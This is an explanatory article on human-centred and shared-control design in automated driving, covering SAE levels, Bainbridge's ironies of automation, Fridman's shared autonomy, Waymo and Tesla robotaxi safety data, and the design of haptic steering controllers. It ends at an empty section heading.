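# Human-centred design and shared decision-making in automated driving systems

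## What the driver and the automation each do

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. It ranges from cruise control that follows the car ahead at a set distance to taxis with no steering wheel. Human-centred design means deciding what a person will do in or around the vehicle and then building the automation to support that person, rather than automating whatever engineers can and leaving the rest to the driver. Some advocates also want the driver and the car to share decisions during the drive. Their main opponents see the human driver as the chief source of danger and would rather remove the driver altogether.

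Both camps rely on a vocabulary that engineers and psychologists have built up since the 1970s, much of it for machines other than cars.

### Three layers of driving

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers. The strategic layer covers whether to make a trip, when, and by what route. The tactical layer covers manoeuvres such as choosing a lane, accepting a gap or overtaking. The operational layer is moment-to-moment control, such as the small steering inputs that keep a car in its lane. BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, puts tactical functions on a scale of seconds and operational ones on a scale of milliseconds.

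Engineers call the lower two layers the dynamic driving task, which includes watching for hazards and responding to them. Route choice falls outside this task, so a robotaxi passenger who picks a destination controls only the strategic layer. A driver who tells the car to overtake and lets it steer makes a tactical decision but leaves the operational work to the car.

### The SAE levels

The usual way to describe how much a car does is a scale of six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards organisation.

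| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds when the automation fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the car, after a takeover request |
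| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System, wherever a human could drive |

Systems at Level 3 and above are called "automated driving systems". Below Level 5, such a system works only inside its operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. If the car leaves that domain or a fault occurs, someone or something must either continue driving or bring the car to a safe state, which engineers call the fallback. In an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016) distinguished the ability to drive from the ability to perform the fallback. A Level 3 system can do all the driving within its domain but may be unable to handle its own failure, so it needs a person ready to take over.

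The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 has little to do with the car's movements, as driving in a traffic jam shows. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. The car follows the queue and stays in its lane while the driver keeps watching. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature that German regulators approved in 2021, also drove slowly in motorway jams, but the driver could watch a film. According to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was on. But the feature worked only on congested motorways in daylight and fine weather, with a detailed map of the area and, by that account, at no more than 64 km/h.

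Mercedes has since dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class. Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a Level 2 system already available in China. 凤凰网 reports that it changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights over a whole journey, but the driver must hold the wheel, watch the road and remain responsible. King's (2026) review, *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, uses the label "Level 2++", which is not on the SAE scale. The pluses refer to the car's capabilities and do not reduce the driver's duties.

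The clearest current case of Level 3 is in Beijing, where BAIC Motor runs a pilot fleet of its Arcfox Alpha S on set routes that include an airport expressway. The fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and aims to deliver Level 3 cars in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). BMW has left Level 3 off the facelifted 7 Series for lack of demand but is still developing it (Padeanu, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

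Robotaxis from Amazon-owned Zoox are an example of Level 4 automation. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator granted Zoox an exemption to charge fares in a vehicle with no provision for a human driver, according to Walford (2026), in *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides*. Because nobody aboard can take over, the system has to handle its own fallback.

Most people who encounter driving automation, though, do so at Level 2. Xinhua reports that 70.5% of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 functions by July 2026.

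The current standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 0 on the next. The levels assign roles by design, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a negligent one. The levels therefore describe what a designer expects of a person, and experiments are needed to find out whether a person can meet that expectation.

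### Sharing control and trading it

The levels also leave out how the driver and the automation work together. Researchers describe this using a distinction from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated submersibles and their manipulator arms. Human and computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when they work on it at different times.

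Under traded control, either the driver or the automation steers at any given time, but not both. For example, when a driver on a motorway wants to pass a lorry, the driver taps the indicator and the car steers itself into the next lane while the driver watches. If the lane markings disappear halfway across, the system issues a takeover request and the driver finishes the manoeuvre alone.

In haptic shared control, the form of shared control that researchers have studied most closely in cars, the driver and a motor on the steering column both turn the wheel. The motor helps while the driver's path is close to the one the software has computed, and pushes back if there is a car in the blind spot. The wheel responds to the two forces combined, so the driver feels the conflict at once and can yield or push through.

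*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) defines shared control more narrowly than common usage, which covers any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a human. A blind-spot warning does not qualify, because the driver still makes the decision and carries it out alone. Emergency braking that overrides the driver is traded control with an automatic trigger. A single car can use both forms. When haptic steering and adaptive cruise control are both on, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. The three authors disagree about which form is better.

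De Winter and colleagues note that basic haptic shared control is already on the market, in the form of steering forces in lane-keeping assistance. SAE International excludes lane-keeping assistance from its levels of driving automation because it acts only momentarily. A designer who starts by picking a level may therefore never come across shared control as an option.

### The ironies of automation

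*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of what goes wrong when people supervise machines. It is about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate and gave little thought to supporting.

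One of those tasks is taking over when something breaks. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to do and when, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost them. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is wrong with the process and controlling it takes more skill than normal. The operator also lacks context. Plant operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Drivers have no such preparation time, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds.

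The operator's other remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where almost nothing happened for more than about half an hour. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most training, because operators get so little practice at work.

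The paper favours automation over human control in some cases. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where a process is simple and inexpensive to stop. Where failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Much of driving unfolds within seconds, so a supporter of driverless cars can cite her as fairly as a supporter of shared control can.

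### Six pitfalls at the wheel

De Winter and colleagues applied this thinking to driving and grouped the later research around six pitfalls, which researchers have studied mostly under traded control.

A driver who only supervises can lose track of the road scene or of what the car is doing. Situation awareness means, for example, noticing that a parked car's front wheel is turned towards the road, understanding that the car may pull out, and expecting to have to brake. Mode awareness means knowing which functions are on. Modern cars combine lane keeping, emergency braking and traffic light detection, and drivers struggle to tell which are active. Someone who thinks the car is still steering after lane centring has switched itself off will drift out of the lane. In some experiments, however, drivers with a reason to stay attentive noticed more with automation on than off, probably because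 steering no longer took up their attention.

Supervising the automation makes the driver's workload uneven. The supervisor's job has long been described as "99% boredom and 1% sudden terror". For example, a driver might spend an hour on an empty motorway, then reach roadworks the system cannot handle and have only a few seconds to make sense of a warning, take in the traffic and steer.

Deskilling is the pitfall people mention most readily, but it is also the least documented. In interviews, some users of Tesla's Autopilot said they felt uncomfortable or a little scared when they had to drive a manual car again. They were describing their confidence, which is not a measure of skill. Direct evidence is scarce because a proper test would have to keep one group away from automation for a long period while another group kept using it. Most of the existing evidence is correlational. One simulator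 study found that short-haul pilots flew better manually than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups flew different aircraft. The best laboratory data are from 1958, when volunteers practised keeping a model plane level and on target, then returned after a break. Those who had been away for a year or two did worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is reassuring for someone returning to manual driving on a quiet road, but 15 minutes is too long for a driver who has ten seconds to take over.

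Behavioural adaptation means that people trade a safety gain for something else, such as speed. In a simulator, drivers chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control than without it. Ships' crews in the mid-twentieth century also sailed faster once they had radar.

Misuse means relying on automation more than is warranted. US crash investigators blamed overreliance for one of the first deaths in a partially automated car, which ran into the side of a truck after the driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. Disuse means leaving a helpful system switched off. Drivers who do this with cruise control or lane keeping say that they can stay in the lane well enough themselves or that the system annoys them. Better automation alone does not solve both problems. In one experiment, drivers braked later in a takeover when the automation had been perfectly reliable than when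 it had worked only half the time. The timing of alerts involves a similar trade-off, because early alerts bring false alarms that teach people to ignore the system, while late ones may leave too little time to act.

### The claims in dispute

An engineer can respond to any of the six pitfalls either by giving the driver more to do or by making the driver unnecessary. Those who favour human-centred automation make three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

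Advocates of human-centred design hold that a human should keep a part in the car's decisions, either by sharing them or by overseeing them with real power to change the outcome. Safety justifies this only if cars that involve a human in their decisions are safer than cars that don't, on the same kinds of road.

They argue that companies that release driving software quickly produce unsafe systems. This claim needs evidence linking the speed of release to the harm, since a company that releases software slowly can also build an unsafe car.

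They also hold that slower, human-centred development is the remedy. Someone could agree that haste is dangerous but argue that a hasty company needs better engineering or a stricter regulator instead. The claim also conflicts directly with the argument that human drivers kill other people every day, so if driverless cars are already safer, every month of delay means more deaths.

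## Deciding whether a human should share the driving

In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018), Lex Fridman, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a car that needs its driver, with much of the engineering devoted to making the car work with that person. Most engineers working on highly automated cars at the time wanted to do without the driver, which Fridman thought was the harder problem.

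### Fridman's case for a shared role

Fridman traced the popular view of driverless cars to three beliefs: driving is easy, humans are bad at it, and humans and automation don't mix well. He held instead that driving is very difficult, that humans are great at it, and that engineers can get people and software to collaborate effectively. Serious crashes are rare per hour of driving, which gives the first two claims some support. His whole proposal depends on the third, which in 2018 was still a goal and not a finding.

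He also set aside the six SAE levels as too vague to guide engineering and kept only two categories. In full autonomy the car needs no human. In "shared autonomy" the driver remains responsible, though the car may do much of the steering and braking. Fridman's term is broader than shared control, since it includes handing the whole task back and forth. Seven principles describe how to build such a car:

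1. Keep the driver in the loop, with enough awareness of the road to take control.
2. Let every component learn from data, especially from recordings of rare situations.
3. Sense the driver's gaze, mental load, activity and hand position, and work as hard on this as on sensing the road.
4. Use the car's perception to tell the driver what the system can and cannot handle, instead of aiming for perfect navigation that the driver never sees into.
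5. Adapt the car to its own driver until it behaves unlike any other car of the same model.
6. Concentrate on communicating the system's flaws, not on removing every one.
7. Judge safety and enjoyment for the whole system, not component by component.

Fridman's team built a prototype along these lines. Its software used camera images to estimate the driver's glance, mental load and activity 30 times a second, and combined these with the scene outside into one estimate of risk. The estimate rose when a driver kept glancing at a phone, and also when a pedestrian appeared while the car was driving itself. A second neural network, trained on human steering, ran alongside the main one to check it. The car also displayed the road as its software perceived it, which Fridman considered more effective than warnings. The paper presents the prototype as an illustration and does not compare its crashes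 or near misses with those of other cars.

The fifth principle, that a car should learn from its driver, is the most contestable. Fridman acknowledged the usual argument for making every car behave alike, that drivers can then learn what to expect. He answered that this learning creates a closeness that helps car and driver work together, and that the driver would bear some responsibility for the car's behaviour, as a trainer does for a horse. But the car could also pick up its driver's bad habits, and a regulator who tests one car learns less about the rest.

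Fridman then listed 15 technologies and rated how well each must work before widespread use. "Good" means that engineers can leave the hardest 1% of cases unsolved, and "exceptional" means that they cannot.

| Technology | Shared autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, mapping, localisation, scene perception, motion control, planning | Good | Exceptional |
| Reaching a safe state, signalling to people outside | Good | Exceptional |
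| Remote operation and links to other vehicles or roadside equipment (all optional) | Good | Exceptional |
| Driver sensing, communication, collaboration, personalisation | Exceptional | Good |

Eleven of the 15 problems get easier if a driver is present, and four get harder. This count is weak evidence that sharing the driving is easier overall, because one of those four could be harder than the other eleven combined. Fridman said the choice depends on whether it is easier to solve driving perfectly or to manage a person's trust and attention perfectly. He thought managing the person was clearly easier.

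### What has happened since 2018

Carmakers have sold millions of people cars that steer while the driver stays responsible, but they were slow to build the parts that Fridman rated "exceptional". In 2018 the only system on sale he could name that used a camera to track the driver's head was General Motors' Super Cruise. Tesla's Model 3 had a camera in the cabin, but as far as he knew Tesla was not using it to assess the driver. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall cars with its Autopilot system because it had not done enough to prevent misuse. The transport engineer Steven Shladover complained in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that the remedy only added warnings. By then Ford and General Motors were using infrared cameras to check where drivers looked.

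Communicating the car's limits has also gone badly. In March 2026, Newsday carried an Associated Press report that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had escalated an investigation of Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving. The agency was examining nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions. The cameras were not detecting hazards, and the software failed to alert drivers quickly to take over. A car built to Fridman's sixth principle would have shown the driver that its cameras could not see.

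It is still unclear whether supervised automation is safer than ordinary driving. Tesla has said that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than a human. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla had counted only crashes with an airbag deployment for its own cars but all crashes, including minor bumps, for other cars. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features. In a letter to NHTSA, two senators blamed gaps in the agency's own data as well as Tesla's statistics (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

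None of this refutes Fridman, since he asked for far closer attention to the driver than Tesla provided. But eight years later, there is still no crash record that supports his approach.

### How many errors the driver can afford to miss

Shladover calculates from NHTSA statistics that US drivers have about one injury crash per 61,000 hours of driving, or seven years of driving day and night, and one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours, or 411 years. Shladover argues that it will be hard to make complex software in an affordable, mass-produced product run that long between failures.

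Now suppose that the automation makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours. In 61,000 hours it makes 61 errors. To match ordinary driving, the driver can miss only one of them, or about 1.6%, and must catch the rest. If the automation improves tenfold, to one error per 10,000 hours, it makes about six in the same period and the driver can miss about 16%. In general:

tolerable share of missed errors = hours between errors ÷ 61,000

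| Hours between dangerous errors | Share the driver can miss | How often someone who drives an hour a day meets an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16% | Every 3 months |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | Every 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 16% | Every 27 years |
| 61,000 | 100% | Every 167 years |

In the last row the automation matches human drivers with nobody supervising it.

The calculation assumes that every missed error causes an injury crash and that the driver causes none. The first assumption overstates the danger of the automation's errors, because many happen on an empty road or end in a scrape. If only one missed error in ten injured someone, the driver could miss 16% of errors at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, and at one per 10,000 hours the car would beat the human average without any help. The second assumption ignores drivers' own mistakes, since people sometimes grab the wheel when the car is doing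 the right thing. If such mistakes caused one injury crash every 122,000 hours, they would use up half the allowance. With the first assumption unchanged, the tolerable share of missed errors at one error per 1,000 hours would then fall to 0.8%.

As the automation improves, the driver will probably miss a larger share of its errors, because rare errors are harder to stay alert for. The table's higher tolerance for missed errors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that supervision gets easier. A person who meets an error once in 27 years has no practice at spotting one, and each uneventful trip makes watching seem less necessary. Bainbridge's point about fading vigilance applies here too. As engineers fix the common faults, those that remain are likely to be unusual ones that the driver has never seen.

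Better automation can make the combination of car and driver less safe. If errors come every 1,000 hours and the driver misses 1% of them, there is one injury crash per 100,000 hours, which is comfortably better than the human average. If errors come every 10,000 hours but the driver, now used to a car that rarely errs, misses a quarter of them, there is one injury crash per 40,000 hours, which is worse than driving without automation. These miss rates are invented, and real ones have to come from experiments on driver attention. But a designer who improves the automation should expect the miss rate to rise, and the improvement makes driving safer only if the miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the error rate falls.

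### The case for removing the driver

Google later said that in 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they watched the road at all times. Cameras inside the cars showed that people soon stopped paying attention. One person turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat. Google gave up on a product that relied on supervision and set out to build a car that would never need its passenger to take over.

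The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. The argument for removing the driver now rests largely on Waymo's record. Software does not drink, text or fall asleep, and removing the human supervisor removes the risk that the supervisor will stop paying attention. If driverless cars also crash less than human drivers do, their supporters see no reason to keep a human at the wheel.

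*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, presents two opposing arguments that both draw on drug trials. In *The New York Times*, a neurosurgeon had called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough", noting that more than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the previous year and that doctors stop a drug trial early when the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. A writer whose book, *Driving Intelligence*, was about to be published replied that a company whose trial kills people cannot excuse itself by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway.

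The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because deaths are accepted in drug trials, which are judged by whether more people die with the treatment than without it. But it shows that the first argument requires a fair comparison group.

#### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those of human drivers in the same areas:

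| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up roughly half of all its injury crashes.

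The Waymo counts come from reports that federal rules require operators to file, and the human benchmark comes from police records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers leave out motorways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded areas have more crashes. They also adjust the human injury rate upward, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates Waymo's advantage on those measures.

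They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once per 100 miles is doing no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

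The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo improves on today's traffic, but not for helping a sober, careful person with a new car decide whether to give up driving. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses this limitation. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

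#### Independent checks and what remains unknown

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, analysed the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

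Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall and 81% lower for injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and count different crashes, but a single percentage doesn't show how much the result depends on which crashes are counted.

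Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical because crash data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS itself complains about the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out how often the other companies' cars crash. Waymo's record therefore supports removing the driver from a Waymo, but not from a competitor's car with different sensors and software.

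The other gap in the evidence is deaths. A 2016 RAND study, whose abstract Schneier quotes, estimated that automated cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Waymo has enough miles to settle the question for injuries on city streets, but says it does not yet have enough for a separate result on fatal crashes. At an average of 20 to 30 mph, 271 million miles is 9 to 14 million hours, in which human drivers would have only two to four fatal crashes by Shladover's figure. Even the 95% cut in serious crashes is based on about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. That difference is far too large to be luck, but a single month with several serious crashes could change the percentage.

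Waymo's published comparison also excludes motorways, where its mileage is still limited, and its cities get almost no snow. Its cars can request advice from remote staff, so people are still part of the system even when there is no driver in the car.

Nobody has compared Waymo on the same streets with a well-designed shared system, in which an attentive driver uses good automation, as Fridman proposed. The available studies compare driverless cars with the whole population of human drivers, most of whom had little or no automation, so they show only that removing the driver can beat ordinary driving.

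### The Cybercab

Tesla has committed more fully than most companies to a car with no driver. Its two-seat Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. The company began offering rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, with dozens of cars on the streets, according to an Associated Press report in NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

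NHTSA opened an investigation dated the same day. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks afterwards. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal safety standard, although some of those standards concern brake pedals and mirrors. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles. Investigators will examine how far the certification relies on Tesla's view that certain standards do not apply to a car without controls. Zoox, by contrast, asked for and received an exemption. NHTSA is rewriting the standards to suit automated vehicles but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026) reports that on 15 September the agency ordered Tesla to justify its certification under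 oath, with $139 million at stake.

The investigation concerns whether the car is legal, so its outcome won't show whether the software drives well. Tesla's mileage is also too low to show much. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about one million unsupervised miles in September, some 200 million behind Waymo. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers have a serious crash about once every five million miles, so a fleet could be considerably more dangerous than human drivers and still have no serious crashes after one million miles.

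If the software in an ordinary Tesla cannot cope, someone can get in and drive, but nobody can do this in a Cybercab or a Zoox because neither has manual controls. Tesla has accordingly kept the Cybercab's operational design domain narrow. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, described a passenger whose short journey took over an hour because the car could not use highways.

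### When each choice makes sense

A designer has to choose for a particular vehicle and a particular set of roads. Four conditions matter most.

The decision depends first on how varied the car's surroundings are. In a limited area, a company can map every street, collect the rare cases and keep the car out of places where it has not been shown to work. That favours removing the driver, and it is how Waymo began. A private car that must go anywhere will keep meeting situations that nobody tested, from flooded lanes to farm tracks, and for now it needs a person who can drive. The worst case is automation that fails too often to go without a driver but too rarely to keep one alert. A designer in that position should either restrict where the car operates until it can drive without help or give the driver a continuous part in the driving, instead of asking them to watch for hours.

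Speed limits what anyone can do about an error. A car travels 17 metres in two seconds at 30 km/h and 61 metres at 110 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is about 13 times as long at the higher speed. A slow vehicle can handle most uncertain situations by braking, which makes it a good candidate for driverless operation. At motorway speed, a supervisor whose attention has drifted will often react too late, but there is also the least public evidence for driverless cars. The case for shared driving, with the driver's hands already on the wheel and contributing to the steering, is therefore strongest at that speed.

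Removing the driver also requires somewhere safe to stop. A taxi on a city street can pull over at a free kerb, but a car cannot stop safely in a tunnel, on a level crossing or on a motorway without a hard shoulder. If the route includes such places, either the automation or a person on board must be able to drive the car out of them even after a fault.

Finally, the choice depends on who will use the vehicle and who will own it. A shared role is no use to someone who is blind, drunk or twelve years old, yet these people are among those a driverless car could help most. It suits a licensed driver who uses the same car every day, learns its weaknesses and wants to drive. A taxi company can clean sensors, watch for faults and send staff to a stranded car, while a private owner may do none of this. Tesla is about to test that difference by selling driverless cars to the public. Levin reported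 on 3 December, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, that the first Cybercabs would go on sale that month for $29,990 each, plus a $299 monthly subscription. They will work only in certain zones, and Musk said that Tesla had not yet finished the software that would keep a privately owned one from getting stuck.

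## Sharing control through the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel. Its main appeal is that drivers are already steering when the automation makes a mistake, so they don't have to be called back to the task. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) started from the broad agreement among design guidelines that people should interact continuously with automation and keep final authority over it. De Winter and colleagues recount that the aim is more to keep drivers involved, so that they catch the automation's errors, than to make ordinary driving more accurate.

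### From a planned path to a force

A haptic steering system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Software reads the sensors and plans a path for the next few seconds.
2. It works out the steering-wheel angle that would keep the car on that path, called the reference angle.
3. It subtracts the wheel's actual angle from the reference angle to get the steering error.
4. The motor applies a torque, or turning force, that grows with the error.
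5. The driver goes along with the torque or resists it, and the cycle starts again from wherever the car now is.

In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a loop like this to teach people to race in a simulator. Ten times a second, their software planned the next four seconds of driving. They designed it to find a way back to the track after the learner steered off it.

The simplest rule for the motor is:

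T = K(θ_ref − θ)

T is the motor's torque, θ_ref is the reference angle, θ is the wheel's actual angle and K is the stiffness. The motor acts like a spring whose resting position moves as the road bends.

Suppose that K is 0.1 newton-metres (N·m) per degree and that the software's target wheel angle is 10 degrees to the left, to pass a parked van. A driver who holds the wheel straight has to resist 0.1 × 10 = 1 N·m, roughly the torque from a half-litre bottle of water hanging from the side of the rim. If an engineer doubles K, the driver can still hold the wheel straight but has to resist 2 N·m.

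A spring pulls only when it is stretched, so it can't by itself hold the wheel at the angle a bend needs. The tyres pull the wheel back towards the centre, for example by 0.07 N·m per degree. If a bend needs 10 degrees of steering and the driver lets go, the wheel settles at about 6 degrees, where the two pulls balance, and the car runs wide. Doubling the stiffness K brings the wheel only to about 7 degrees. It works better if the motor supplies the 0.7 N·m that the bend needs before any error appears. Engineers call this feedforward, and they call correcting existing errors feedback.

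### Four design choices

Older controllers often mixed the choice of path with the choice of force, so an engineer could not change one without changing the other. Van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017) described an architecture that separates them in *Four design choices for haptic shared control*. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) built the first controller with this architecture in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*.

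| Design choice | What it determines | What Scholtens and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Human-compatible reference | The path that the motor supports | A path from a driver model fitted to the average of their 16 drivers |
| Strength of haptic feedback | How hard the motor corrects a departure from the path | A torque that grows with errors in position and heading |
| Level of haptic support | How much of the steering for a bend the motor supplies without waiting for an error | A torque proportional to the steering angle the path requires |
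| Level of haptic authority | How stiff the wheel becomes around the reference angle, and so how hard it is to overrule | No added stiffness |

The 16 drivers steered through bends in a simulator at a fixed 86 km/h. They drove with the new controller, with an older one that aimed for the centre of the lane 0.7 seconds ahead, and with no help. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the driver and the motor pushed in opposite directions. Compared with the older controller, the new one cut conflicts by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's torque by a factor of 3.2. But the drivers did not rate the new controller significantly more useful or satisfying than the older one or unaided driving.

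Feedforward seems to account for much of the improvement. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) describes a later simulator experiment in which more feedforward support reduced torque conflict by 70% and steering effort by 81%, and this time drivers preferred it. These results are good for comfort, but a driver who supplies about a fifth of the former effort is moving towards the role of supervisor, which haptic shared control is meant to avoid.

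### How tuning goes wrong

Engineers often set these values by trial and error, as Huijsing and colleagues note.

If the torque is too strong, the driver has to steer against it. *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) describes a trade-off between performance and acceptance, in which drivers prefer controllers with little authority. The racing coach is an extreme case, because at full assistance its motor cancelled whatever torque the learner applied, so the learner's steering had no effect.

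One remedy is to stiffen the wheel only when the driver needs help, but the designer has to define that need well. An earlier system stiffened the wheel as the car moved away from the centre of the lane. This increased drivers' effort, because most people are content anywhere safely inside the lane. Zwaan and colleagues instead based the stiffness on the time left before the car would cross a lane marking. In a test with 14 participants, this produced less conflict and a lower workload than a constantly stiff wheel.

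De Winter and colleagues point out that the system's torque on the steering wheel can be too weak to feel when the car is close to its planned path or the driver's grip is light. The driver then can't tell by touch whether the system is on. If the driver lets go, the motor may not be able to hold the lane well alone.

Torque of the right size can also guide the car along the wrong path. Suppose a driver moves out to give a cyclist more room while the software aims for the centre of the lane. The motor then pulls the car towards the cyclist, and a higher K makes it pull harder. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* reports that controllers which include a model of the driver produce fewer conflicts at the wheel. However, a model of the average driver would still be wrong for some drivers, and for most drivers some of the time.

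Drivers may resist even a good path if they do not know where it leads. In *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil and Barendswaard (2019) observe that a force on the wheel conveys what the automation is doing now, but not what it will do in a few seconds. A tug to the left could mean that the car is avoiding a pothole or beginning to overtake. They therefore explored adding a visual display.

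### Coupled steering and blended inputs

Another way to stop the driver and motor from pushing the steering wheel in opposite directions is to disconnect the steering wheel from the front wheels. Haptic shared control normally uses coupled steering, in which the angle of the steering wheel always determines the angle of the front wheels. A steer-by-wire car replaces the mechanical link with an electronic one, so software can combine the driver's command with its own before the front wheels turn, which is called input blending.

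The simplest version adds the two commands together. In *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025) did this for a car's speed during lane changes, though only in computer simulations. Other systems take a weighted average.

Averaging the driver's and the software's steering commands can be worse than following either one. If a box is in the road, and the driver steers 10 degrees right while the software steers 10 degrees left, an equal blend sends the car straight into the box. With haptic shared control, two equal forces on the coupled wheel could produce the same result, but the driver would feel the motor pulling the other way and could give in or easily overrule it by pushing harder. Blending spares the driver that annoying tug, but the driver may then feel no disagreement at all, and pushing harder does not help.

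### Abbink against De Winter

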